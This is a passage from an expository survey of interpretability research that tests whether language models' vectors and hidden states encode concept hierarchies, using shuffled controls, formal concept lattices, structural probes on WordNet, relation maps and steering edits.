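A genuine kind can even do worse than a random subset. Suppose all the animal words share one component, the birds also share a second, and the mammals a third. The three components are orthogonal and equally long, and we ignore the differences between individual words. If birds make up a fifth of the animal words and mammals the rest, the average for "animal" is weighted towards mammals. The cosine between v(animal) and the step from "animal" to "bird" is −0.33, even though the vectors distinguish birds from mammals perfectly. A large random subset of the animal words would give a cosine close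 to 0.

So the independent samples show that set inclusion doesn't fully explain the result for the original vectors, but they don't establish the hierarchy. They are mainly another sign that words under the same concept share a direction. The projections of held-out words show this more directly. Shuffling reduced the average projection from about 1 to about 0, and neither near-orthogonality nor set inclusion can explain that drop, because the held-out words don't contribute to the vector. This is the strongest evidence left after the critique, but it concerns membership in single concepts and leaves open how the vectors of a parent and its child relate to each other.

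It also doesn't show where the shared direction comes from. Nava and Wyart repeated the test with independent 70% samples on vectors derived from a simple model of how often words occur near each other, and also found cosines close to 0.

### Choosing controls for geometric claims

Plots of real and shuffled results can make a difference look convincing without saying how often chance would produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a formal test. The title alludes to a study from 2009 in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon and, without the proper statistical corrections, found apparent brain activity. In the proposed test, researchers choose a statistic, such as the average scaled projection of held-out words, and calculate it for the real model and for B randomised versions. The p-value is

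p = (1 + the number of randomised versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If none of 99 randomised versions scores as high as the real model, the p-value is 1/100 = 0.01. With only one randomised version, the p-value can't be lower than 0.5, however much higher the real model scores.

A low p-value only rules out the kind of randomness used in the comparison. Suppose researchers estimate concept vectors from complete word lists and test how close the angles are to 90°. If they randomise by drawing new parent and child lists separately, the lists will rarely share words, and the real hierarchy will look highly significant. If they keep the lists but shuffle which vector belongs to which word, most of that significance should disappear. The second comparison is the right one because it preserves the overlap between the lists, which could produce angles near 90° even for meaningless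 categories.

For a claim that a hierarchy appears in the geometry of a model's vectors, the following controls cover the problems above:

- Calculate or simulate the value that meaningless lists would give, and compare the result with that value. It may not be 0.
- Shuffle the vectors among the tokens while keeping the size and overlap of every word list.
- Score words that played no part in estimating the concept vector, and keep all forms of a word on the same side of the split.
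- Replace each child with a random subset of its parent's words. If the subsets pass as often as the real children, the test doesn't detect the lower level of the hierarchy.
- Score words from sibling categories as well as random tokens.
- Repeat the test on untrained vectors, and on the trained vectors without whitening.
- Repeat each randomisation many times and report the spread of the results.

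## Testing for structure built from attributes

The tests on Gemma define a concept by a list of words and look for a vector that fits the list. Formal concept analysis instead defines a concept by its attributes. It requires a table of objects and their attributes, which researchers have tried to extract from a model's predictions and from its vectors.

### Tables from fill-in-the-blank predictions

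Xiong and Staab used fill-in-the-blank models from the BERT family. One pass over "The ___ is an animal that can fly" gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which fills the "fly" column for every animal with a single-token name. The researchers wrote three patterns for each dataset, averaged the probabilities across patterns or took the maximum, then applied the threshold and built the lattice.

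They compared the results with tables of official languages from the database Wikidata, animal behaviours compiled by hand, and symptoms from a public dataset. The scores below are the best any of their models achieved.

| Dataset | Objects × attributes | Share of cells with a cross | F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and official languages | 165 × 45 | 2.6% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
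| Animals and behaviours | 354 × 25 | 40.3% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Diseases and symptoms | 122 × 33 | 6.8% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

F1 combines precision (the share of predicted crosses that are right) with recall (the share of true crosses that the method finds). Mean average precision measures how well a ranking puts the true crosses first, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of cells that have a cross. By this measure, the method does far better than chance on languages and clearly better on diseases, but on animals it scores 0.42, barely above the 0.40 expected from a random ranking. Its F1 on animals is 0.65, compared with about 0.57 for a table with a cross in every cell.

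Word frequency may be part of the problem. Suppose BERT gives "dog" a probability of 0.002 in the sentence about flying and "kestrel" only 0.0004, because "kestrel" is a rare word. Any threshold low enough to include "kestrel" would also include "dog". Dividing each probability by the animal's probability in a neutral sentence, such as "The ___ is an animal", would reduce this effect.

The results also depend on a model's training data. BioBERT, a version of BERT trained on biomedical text, did much better on symptoms than the standard models. Xiong and Staab prove that in an idealised corpus, where every sentence states one true pair of an object and an attribute, counting the pairs recovers the table of objects and attributes. Counting works less well on real text, because a sentence like "penguins cannot fly" also puts "penguin" next to "fly".

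The language lattice included a concept that nobody had named in advance: regions where people speak both German and French, with Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium among its members. This is evidence about BERT's answers, not about the geometry of its vectors, because a lookup table with the same answers would produce the same lattice. When Xiong and Staab tried to predict the crosses from the distance between an object's vector and an attribute's vector, the mean average precision for languages was 0.03, about the level of chance.

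### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, by Xiong, examines the vectors of models that predict the next token, rather than BERT's answers. Each attribute has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ. The vectors that meet this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap.

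Suppose "fly" has the direction (1, 0), "hunt" has the direction (0, 1), and both thresholds are 0.5. An eagle at (0.9, 1) exceeds both thresholds, so it lies in the region for birds of prey. A dove at (0.9, 0) exceeds only the first. Adding an attribute can only shrink the region, just as concepts lower in a lattice have more attributes and fewer objects. If the directions are linearly independent, we can also make every threshold 0 by moving the origin, which here means subtracting (0.5, 0.5) from every object.

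Unlike a claim about right angles, the claim that a flat boundary separates fliers from other animals doesn't require a choice of inner product.

However, half-spaces are so flexible that finding suitable ones may reveal little. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that, for a finite set of objects, some intersection of half-spaces contains exactly the members of a concept if no other object lies in the members' convex hull. In thousands of dimensions, an object rarely lies in the convex hull of others, so even an arbitrary list of words usually meets this condition.

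The existence theorem in Xiong's paper also covers arbitrary directions, so the important measure is how well the resulting table and order agree with outside labels.

### The soft inclusion score

Real objects don't fall neatly on either side of a boundary, so Xiong replaces strict containment with a score. Each concept C has a profile π, which lists the average dot product of its vectors with each attribute direction, rescaled so that the whole profile has length 1. The degree to which A is included in B is

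Inclusion(A ⊑ B) = Σ w(π_B(m)) · σ(π_A(m)) / Σ w(π_B(m))

where both sums run over the attributes m, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and w(x) = log(1 + exp(x)). The weight w makes an attribute count for more if B has it strongly, and σ measures how far A has it too.

Take two attributes, "fly" and "hunt", and let the profile of "flier" be (1, 0) and the profile of "bird of prey" be (0.71, 0.71). For "flier", the weights are w(1) = 1.31 and w(0) = 0.69, and both of the bird of prey's entries give σ(0.71) = 0.67. So

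Inclusion(bird of prey ⊑ flier) = (1.31 × 0.67 + 0.69 × 0.67) / (1.31 + 0.69) = 0.67

The score in the other direction is 0.62, so the formula correctly scores "birds of prey are fliers" higher than "fliers are birds of prey". A wolf with the profile (−0.71, 0.71) is a flier to degree 0.45.

These scores aren't degrees of containment in the ordinary sense, though a good cut-off could still separate true pairs from false ones. "Flier" is included in itself to degree 0.65, which is lower than the score for the bird of prey. No score can exceed 0.73, because no entry in a profile of length 1 can be larger than 1. With many attributes, the entries are small and the scores are close together. If a profile has 50 entries of 0.1 and 50 of −0.1, the concept is included in itself to degree 0.502 and in its exact opposite to degree 0.498.

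Expanding the formula for small entries, a calculation that isn't in the paper, shows what determines the direction of inclusion:

Inclusion(A ⊑ B) − Inclusion(B ⊑ A) ≈ (average entry of π_A − average entry of π_B) / 4

In the example, this gives (0.71 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.05, which matches the difference between 0.67 and 0.62. So the concept with the higher average profile counts as the more specific one, whichever attributes produce that average. This isn't unreasonable, since the lower of two comparable concepts in a lattice does have more attributes. The rest of the score is mostly the similarity between the two profiles, which is the same in both directions. A simpler rule that combines similarity with a count of each concept's attributes might therefore predict the hierarchy equally well, and would be a useful baseline.

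### Recovering the table and the hierarchy

Xiong tested three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, on five parts of WordNet. Xiong computed each object's vector by averaging the last layer's hidden states over the tokens in its name, then over its synonyms. The direction for an attribute comes from a discriminant estimator like the one Park and colleagues used, except that it compares objects with and without the attribute. The threshold lies midway between the average projections of the two groups.

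The paper compares these fitted directions with a random baseline and with a simpler method based on group averages. The table gives F1 scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B as percentages.

| Domain | Objects | Attributes | Crosses, averages | Crosses, fitted | "Is a", averages | "Is a", fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 7,342 | 100 | 63.7 | 82.5 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plant | 7,704 | 145 | 63.3 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
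| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 68.1 | 80.1 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Event | 1,009 | 60 | 63.9 | 71.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 68.4 | 75.0 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

The random baseline for the crosses scored 45–50% in every domain. The other two models gave broadly similar results for the fitted directions. Larger LLaMA models did slightly better on animals, plants and food, and much better on events and cognition. Xiong suggests that concrete things have perceptible attributes, which smaller models already capture.

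These scores are hard to interpret without knowing which objects the estimator was trained on. The paper refers to a training set but doesn't describe how Xiong split the data. LLaMA-3.1-8B's vectors have 4,096 coordinates, more than the number of objects in three of the domains. Barring exact coincidences, a flat boundary can separate any labelling of so few objects, including a random one. By a theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965, a flat boundary can almost certainly separate a random labelling of the 7,342 animals too, because there are fewer than twice as many animals as coordinates. A high score on the training objects would therefore mean very little.

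Events form the smallest dataset and should be the easiest to memorise, yet they have the lowest scores for crosses. This suggests that the directions were tested on objects not used to fit them. If so, the scores are good evidence that attributes can be read from the vectors. Fitting directions to scrambled labels and scoring them on the same held-out objects would show how much the fitting contributes to the scores.

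Even with a proper random split, a direction can score well by detecting a group of animals rather than the attribute being tested. WordNet lists many breeds of dog, and nearly all of them have fur, bear live young and eat meat. If some breeds are in the training set and others in the test set, a direction that detects dogs will score well on all three attributes. Fitting a direction for "can fly" only to birds and insects, then testing it on bats, would show whether it detects flying or just those groups.

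The paper also plots the attribute directions and finds sensible clusters, such as "swim in the water" next to "live in sea". But two attributes with nearly the same labels will have nearly the same estimated direction, so the clusters may come from the labels.

The "is a" results are weaker. They are above the baselines for LLaMA and Gemma in every domain, but for Mistral on plants the fitted directions scored 57.1%, below the 60.5% for the averages. The random baseline also makes some of the gaps look larger than they are. On food, it scored 33.3% for LLaMA and Mistral, with 25% precision and 50% recall. Giving every pair the same answer would produce exactly these figures if half the pairs are true and the scores are averaged over both answers. Guessing separately for each pair would score about 50%.

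The choice of false pairs matters too, and the paper doesn't explain it. If they are mostly unrelated, such as "beagle is a herring", similarity alone is enough to reject them. Reversed pairs, such as "dog is a beagle", would test the direction of the hierarchy. Shared words can also make true pairs easier to identify, since "German shepherd dog" contains the name of its ancestor "dog" and the method averages over all the tokens. Removing such pairs would show how much of the score depends on this overlap.

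### Meets and joins

The meet of "flier" and "hunter" should be the concept that has the attributes of both. Xiong's paper defines it this way too. If A has the attributes Y_A and B has the attributes Y_B, their meet is the region that satisfies everything in Y_A ∪ Y_B. But in the experiments, the paper calculates the meet's profile by taking the smaller of the two concepts' values for each attribute, and the join's profile by taking the larger.

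| | fly | hunt |
|---|---|---|
| flier | 1 | 0 |
| hunter | 0 | 1 |
| Smaller value (the paper's meet) | 0 | 0 |
| Larger value (the paper's join) | 1 | 1 |

This is backwards. A bird of prey needs both attributes, so the larger values describe the meet. The smaller values describe the join because they keep only what fliers and hunters have in common, and the proof in the paper's appendix also gives the join only the shared attributes. Taking the minimum would be correct for the membership of a single object. For example, an eagle that is a flier to degree 0.9 and a hunter to degree 0.8 is both to degree 0.8. The rule reverses for profiles because adding requirements to a concept removes members from it.

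For the quantitative test, Xiong sampled 200 pairs of concepts per domain that share a descendant and an ancestor in WordNet. The method ranks every candidate, and its score is the average of 1/rank for the correct answer. In a bar chart, the method scores higher than both the random baseline and a ranking by similarity to the average of the two concepts' vectors. The paper describes the correct meet as the lowest shared descendant, but a meet is by definition the highest concept below both.

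The published examples suggest that the method is partly just finding words similar to the inputs. For the meet of "eagle" and "falcon" it returns "hawk", "osprey" and "condor", none of which is both an eagle and a falcon. The meet of "horse" and "zebra" includes "pony" and "foal", and "stallion" appears under both their meet and their join. The joins look better, with "canine" for "dog" and "wolf" and "ungulate" for "horse" and "zebra". Rerunning the test with the minimum and maximum exchanged would help check how much similarity matters. If the scores barely changed, they would mostly reflect similarity.

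### Where the labels come from

GPT-4o supplied both the attributes and the labels for Xiong's tables. Oneata, Elliott and Frank relied on it less in *Seeing What Tastes Good* (2025). They took 278 attributes from lists that people had written about everyday objects, and used GPT-4o only to label which of 1,854 concepts had each attribute. For the ten attributes they checked, GPT-4o reproduced 94–100% of the concept–attribute pairs in the human lists. It also added many pairs, raising the number of concepts labelled as laying eggs from 39 to 83. People often leave out obvious facts, so many of the additions are probably right, but comparing them with incomplete lists can't show which are wrong.

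Oneata and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each attribute and tested it on concepts it had not seen. Image models trained without any text did about as well as language models, even on attributes about an object's function or general knowledge of it. A photograph seldom shows whether an animal lays eggs, but it does show that the animal is a bird, so this result supports the worry that a probe for an attribute may actually detect a kind of thing. However, Oneata and colleagues also cite earlier work in which word vectors reliably encoded attributes shared by things of different kinds, such as being dangerous.

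Labels from people would make agreement with a model more informative. *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (2025) includes crowd-sourced feature lists for 786 concrete objects, and researchers could use these lists alone as a test set that no language model wrote.

Tests that use invented properties don't need such labels. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested whether models extend a new property from a category, such as birds, to its members, such as sparrows. A model can't have memorised the answer, because the property wasn't in its training data. Both the hierarchy and the similarity between the concepts affected the models' answers, so a test of "is a" relations needs to include pairs of similar concepts where neither is a kind of the other.

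## Recovering distances and relations from hidden layers

Researchers can test a hierarchy one link at a time by checking "is a" pairs. To recover a whole tree at once, they look for a part of the hidden states where the distance between two words matches the number of links between their concepts. They can do this at any layer and with names of any length. But they usually have to fit the distance to the tree first, so a good match may come more from the fitting than from the model.

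### Why researchers square the distance

In ordinary space, plain distances can't match the path lengths of most trees. In the running example, "animal" is linked to "organism", "bird" and "fish". The path from "bird" to "fish" has two links and passes through "animal", so "animal" would have to lie halfway along the straight line between them. It would also have to lie halfway between "bird" and "organism". That would put "fish" and "organism" at the same point, although they are two links apart.

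Squared distances don't have this problem. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, prove this by giving each link its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Every concept then sits one step of length 1 from its parent:

animal = 0

bird = e₁

owl = e₁ + e₂

fish = e₃

The difference between "owl" and "fish" is e₁ + e₂ − e₃. By Pythagoras' theorem, its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is the number of links on the path from owl to bird to animal to fish.

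A tree with n concepts needs n − 1 dimensions for an exact fit, but Coenen and colleagues point out that random steps come close in far fewer, because random directions are nearly orthogonal. In 200 dimensions, for example, the sum of ten random steps of length 1 has an average squared length of 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.95.

Park and colleagues also predicted that a child's vector is its parent's vector plus a step orthogonal to it. Matching path lengths is stricter because it also requires the steps to two siblings to be orthogonal to each other. In the three-token model, the steps from "animal" to "bird" and to "fish" point in opposite directions. The squared distance between "bird" and "fish" is therefore 2, which is four times the squared distance from "animal" to either of them. To match path lengths, it should be only twice as large. So a model can satisfy the orthogonality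 that Park and colleagues predicted without matching path lengths.

### The structural probe

In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) first used squared distances to look for grammar. In the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is next to "was". But the chef was the one out of food, so in the grammatical tree "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away.

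A hidden state also contains plenty of information that has nothing to do with the tree, so the probe first multiplies it by a matrix B, which can shrink or discard the irrelevant directions:

predicted distance between i and j = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the hidden states of two words. The researchers choose B to minimise the total of

|d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

over many pairs of words, where d(i, j) is the number of links between them. Hewitt and Manning found suitable matrices for BERT and ELMo, two early language models, but not for simpler baselines. One baseline, which *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* illustrates, gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

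Choosing B defines an inner product, uᵀBᵀBv, which is fitted to the labels, unlike the causal inner product. A change of coordinates doesn't matter, because refitting B can undo it. But B is very flexible. For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, a B that keeps 200 dimensions has 819,200 adjustable numbers. A good match is therefore evidence only when it holds on words that the researchers didn't use to fit B.

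Like cosine similarities, distances don't show which of two words is the parent and which is the child, so Hewitt and Manning fitted a second matrix B to make ‖Bh‖² match a word's depth in the tree. *H-Probes* (2026), which studies models solving tree problems, also uses one probe for distance and another for depth.

### Path lengths in WordNet

Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the structural probe to 35,352 nouns from WordNet. To limit ambiguity, they looked for a word unique to each synset and dropped many narrow synsets whose words have other senses. They fitted a 200-dimensional probe at each layer and correlated the predicted path lengths with the real ones on held-out words. The table gives the score at each model's best layer, including for audio models, which received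 the nouns as synthetic speech.

| Model | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0, 94M parameters | environmental sounds | 0.07 |
| Wav2vec 2.0, 94M | music | 0.07 |
| Wav2vec 2.0, 315M | French speech | 0.13 |
| Wav2vec 2.0, 315M | English speech | 0.15 |
| Pythia, 70M | text | 0.12 |
| Pythia, 1.4B | text | 0.29 |
| Llama 2, 7B | text | 0.42 |
| Llama 2, 13B | text | 0.42 |

A correlation of 0.42 is well above zero, but the predicted distances account for only about 18% of the variance in the real ones (0.42² = 0.18). On grammatical trees, the larger Llama model scored 0.82. The limit of 200 dimensions probably doesn't explain the low correlation, since random steps in 200 dimensions would reproduce WordNet's distances much more closely.

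The audio models show that part of the score has nothing to do with meaning. "Dog" and "hunting dog" are close in WordNet, and they also sound alike. This overlap probably explains why a model trained on French scored slightly higher than the smallest Pythia model. Shared words can raise text models' scores too, though they can't easily explain a score of 0.42. Orhan and colleagues compared the trained models with an untrained audio model. An untrained Llama would be a better baseline, because it would receive the same tokens for "dog" and "hunting dog" as the trained one.

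Scores rose over the early layers and fell towards the last, so the input vectors alone don't explain the result. The directions the probe used for WordNet were also largely separate from those it used for grammar. The overlap between the two sets was about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly what two random 200-dimensional subspaces would have in a model of this size.

The split between training and test words makes the task easier than it sounds. Orhan and colleagues put about 20% of each WordNet category into the test set, so the probe had already been fitted on many other birds when it had to place a new one. Holding out all the birds would test whether the same B works for a branch not used in the fitting. Sakata and colleagues used this kind of split for places, training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

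Long paths may not be worth predicting exactly. Orhan and colleagues note that a model needs to place "dog" more precisely relative to "cat" than relative to "river". They trained a different probe only to put linked concepts closer together than unlinked ones, and it ranked the true neighbours higher than the distance probe did. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) tested whether the geometry of "is a" carries over from direct links to indirect ones, as it should for a transitive relation, and found that scores fell as the WordNet distance grew. A LLaMA model's scores stayed above 0.10 for distances of two to six links but dropped below chance at nine.

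### When the probe learns the task

A probe can score well by learning the task from its training labels, with little help from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this for part-of-speech tagging, where a probe gives each word one of 45 labels, such as "plural noun". In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that it keeps in every sentence, so "owl" might always be a 7. No rule of language connects words to these labels, so the probe has to memorise them.

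They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes tag words almost equally well, but the large network does nearly as well on random labels. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off parts of it during training, but this didn't reliably help.

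Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

A weakness of this method is that a high score on random labels can come from the vectors as well as from the probe. The control assumes that the vectors contain nothing that helps with random labels, but they contain the identity of the word, which a good probe should be able to read. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels and so appeared to be the least selective one tested, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite.

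Random labels for individual words would be too easy a control to beat for the WordNet probe. Each noun occurs only once and the test nouns are new, so memorising labels wouldn't help and every probe would look selective. A useful control has to preserve any shortcut the probe might use. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

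A comparable control for WordNet would move whole branches to random places while leaving each branch intact, so that birds end up under "furniture" and chairs under "animal". If a new probe fitted to this scrambled tree scored as well as the original probe, the original score would show that the model groups birds together, but not that it places birds near fish.

### Fitting a space to WordNet

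Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues (2025) reproduced WordNet's hierarchy far more accurately than any probe has, without using a language model. In *The Geometry of Meaning*, they placed 82,115 nouns in three dimensions and recovered every noun's chain of ancestors perfectly, after choosing one chain for each noun that had several. They used the geometry of special relativity, with two dimensions for space and one for time. An owl is a bird if a signal travelling no faster than light could get from "bird" to "owl". With the speed of light set to 1, this means the time from "bird" to "owl" must be at least as large as the distance between them in space.

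| Concept | Position | Time |
|---|---|---|
| animal | (0, 0) | 0 |
| bird | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 |
| fish | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 |
| owl | (0.3, −0.4) | 1.3 |

In this invented example, "owl" is 0.8 away from "bird" and 0.8 later, so an owl is a bird. "Owl" is 0.5 away from "animal" and 1.3 later, so an owl is also an animal. But "owl" is 0.98 away from "fish" and only 0.7 later, so an owl isn't a fish. The parent of "owl" is the ancestor with the smallest value of time² − distance². This value is 0 for "bird" and 1.44 for "animal", so the parent is "bird".

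The algorithm starts with random positions and moves each child later in time until all the "is a" links hold. In batches of 10,000 nouns, this gave about 90% the right chain of ancestors, and the algorithm then moved the rest until theirs were right too. It uses only the list of links, so it would work equally well for invented categories. The result therefore shows only that WordNet's hierarchy can fit in this space, not that a language model arranges its concepts this way or any other. That isn't enough to support Anabalón and colleagues' conclusion that hierarchical meaning is itself geometric.

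The same applies to hyperbolic embeddings trained on WordNet. *Geometry-Aware Hyperbolic Residual-Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2026) fits vectors to WordNet's noun hierarchy and tests them on links left out of training. Predicting these links doesn't require knowing what the words mean, because "is a" is transitive and many of the missing links follow from the remaining ones. Chaining known links, with no trained model, put about 80% of the right answers in the top ten.

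An embedding of this kind can give each concept whatever position suits the hierarchy. A structural probe has to apply the same matrix to every word's vector, and the language model computed those vectors without access to the labels. If the probe can place a word that wasn't in its training data, the information needed to do so must come from the model's vector for that word. An embedding fitted only to a list of links has no position for a word that isn't on the list.

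### Relation maps

Distances show how closely two things are connected but not what the connection is. The probe in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) uses the distance between two entities to tell whether they are related and the direction to tell which relation it is. The paper acknowledges that the method can't accurately represent many-to-many relations. For example, an eagle hunts both fish and doves. If "hunts" is always the same step from hunter to prey, the step from "eagle" ends at a single point, which "fish" and "dove" would have to share.

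Hernandez, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, replaced the fixed step with a linear function. They worked with triples such as (Miles Davis, plays, trumpet). Let s be the hidden state for "Miles Davis" at an intermediate layer, and let o be the later hidden state from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute some complicated function o = F(s). The researchers approximate it in three steps:

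1. For one example, they calculate the Jacobian J, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly.
2. Near that example, F(s) is approximately Js + c, where c is a constant vector chosen to make the approximation exact for the example itself.
3. They average J and c over several examples of the same relation. This gives a matrix W and a vector b, and the relation map is Ws + b.

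Suppose the hidden states were single numbers and the model squared them. Near s = 1, s² is approximately 2s − 1, and near s = 3 it is approximately 6s − 9. The average of these two approximations is 4s − 5, which gives 3 at s = 2, while the true value is 4. The averaged approximation is good only if the slope doesn't vary much between examples, and here it rises from 2 to 6.

The relation map avoids the problem that trained probes have, because W comes from the model's own computation and isn't fitted to the correct answers. Researchers still choose the examples and the layers.

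Hernandez and colleagues found that a single linear map reproduced the model's answers well for some relations but not for others. For example, it did badly at linking companies to their chief executives, even though the model could often name the executive. A linear map's failure therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

The form of the map suggests which relations it should suit. It gives one output for each subject, so it can take "owl" to "bird" but can't take "bird" to every kind of bird. It also gives similar outputs for similar subjects unless W magnifies the difference between them. This helps when similar subjects share an answer, as when "owl" and "canary" both map to "bird". It is a problem when mapping companies to their chief executives, because similar companies usually have different ones.

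Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, ran the map backwards. As Sakata and colleagues, who use the method to map children to their parents, describe it, the inverse is

s ≈ W†(o − b)

where W† is a low-rank pseudo-inverse of W, which inverts only the directions that W preserves most strongly. Suppose W doubles one coordinate and multiplies another by 0.01. An exact inverse would multiply the second coordinate by 100, turning a small error of 0.1 into an error of 10. The low-rank version ignores that coordinate.

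W takes both "owl" and "canary" to "bird", so its inverse gives a direction that birds should share, but it can't recover either animal from "bird". Researchers average this direction over several examples and scale it to length 1 to get a concept vector for "bird" at an intermediate layer. To classify a new animal, they take the dot product of its hidden state with each concept vector and pick the concept with the largest result.

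Linear maps from specific to general concepts aren't unique to large language models. Nava and Wyart cite a 2014 paper that found them in much simpler word vectors.

### Facts stated in a prompt

Relation maps concern facts that a model learned in training, but researchers also test relations stated in the prompt, often using invented facts. The polar probe, for instance, tests for new structures that a text describes. In these tests, the order of the sentences can matter more than the things they describe.

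Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, gave models lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and asked what one of the people eats. Zhou then measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt changed when the question switched from Alice to Bob. The change pointed in nearly the same direction for new pairs of names, with an average cosine of 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. The direction should have varied with the names if the models represented the question by the person's name. When Zhou reversed the order of the facts, the direction reversed too.

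Zhou's explanation is that the hidden state is approximately

h = c + aₚ

where c depends on the text and aₚ depends only on whether the question is about the first fact, the second fact and so on. The vector aₚ acts like an address. It tells the later layers which fact to read, and the text supplies what that fact contains.

In these lists, Bob is both the second person named and the subject of the second fact. To separate the two, Zhou used lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person named, but her fact is the second. For questions about people like Carol, the hidden state was closer to the typical state for the fact's position than to the typical state for the name's position in 96–99% of cases.

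Zhou also calculated the average change in the hidden state from the first fact to the second, then added it to the hidden state for a question about the first fact in a new list. If Petra eats the buckwheat and Freya eats the amaranth, the model should now answer "amaranth" when asked what Petra eats. Across all switches between positions in lists of four facts, Qwen gave the intended answer in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never worked. A vector calculated only from sentences about eating worked nearly as well for other relations, once Zhou adjusted its length.

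That vector is easy to misinterpret. A researcher who always stated Bob's fact second could find a direction that reliably switches the answer to Bob's food and conclude that it encodes Bob, or the relation between Bob and the pear, when it actually encodes "second fact". Zhou measured hidden states at the end of the question, but earlier studies also found information about order in the hidden states of the names themselves, where researchers would apply a probe for relations.

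The same could happen with an invented hierarchy. If the prompt always introduces the bleggs before the rubes, a probe could separate them by their order. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the sentences between prompts and testing the probe on orders it wasn't trained on. They should also include sentences with two subjects, so that the order of the names differs from the order of the facts. The problem is less likely to affect tests of whether a model represents an owl as a bird, unless the prompt lists similar facts.

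## Changing the representation to see whether the model uses the structure

A relation map can show that "Japan" can be read from the hidden state of "Tokyo", but not that the model uses this information. To test whether it does, researchers change the hidden state partway through the model and check whether the answer changes to match. Later layers then have to process the change, which they did not in the steering experiment on Gemma's unembedding vectors.

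### Editing a concept's parent

Sakata and colleagues ran this test on four models and five hierarchies: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. A typical chain runs from Lionel Messi to soccer player to athlete. They kept only the items whose parent the model could pick in a multiple-choice question, so the results concern facts the model had already learned.

They fitted a separate relation map for each level of each hierarchy, using eight examples, and tested it on branches not used in the fitting. They then inverted the map to get a direction for each parent. The test of generalisation is a little weaker than it sounds, because although the map for places was fitted without examples from Asia, the direction for "Japan" still comes from labelled examples of places in Japan.

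To move Tokyo from Japan to France, they change its hidden state h at every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v(France) − v(Japan))

Here v(France) and v(Japan) are the directions for the two countries, each of length 1, and β sets the strength of the edit. For Llama 3.1 8B, β is 0.085. If the two directions are orthogonal, their difference has length 1.41, so each edit adds a vector about 12% as long as the hidden state. The edit succeeds if the model then gives "France" a higher probability than "Japan". These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five hierarchies:

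| Source of the directions | Right parent read | Edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Relation map | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average hidden state of a parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Random, same length | – | 0.0014 |

The linear classifier can't predict a parent it wasn't trained on, so the researchers gave it some of the test data. The relation map still did better despite this advantage. Relation maps read parents more accurately than the classifier and the averages in all 20 combinations of model and hierarchy, and steered best in 18.

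The criterion for success is lenient, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In separate edits that moved each item to a sibling of its old parent (from Japan to China, for example), the new parent ranked first among all the options 31% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, up from 1% before the edit. The edits also had side effects. When the researchers applied an edit such as Japan to France to an item with a third parent, such as a town in Egypt, the model got wrong 21% of the items it had previously got right.

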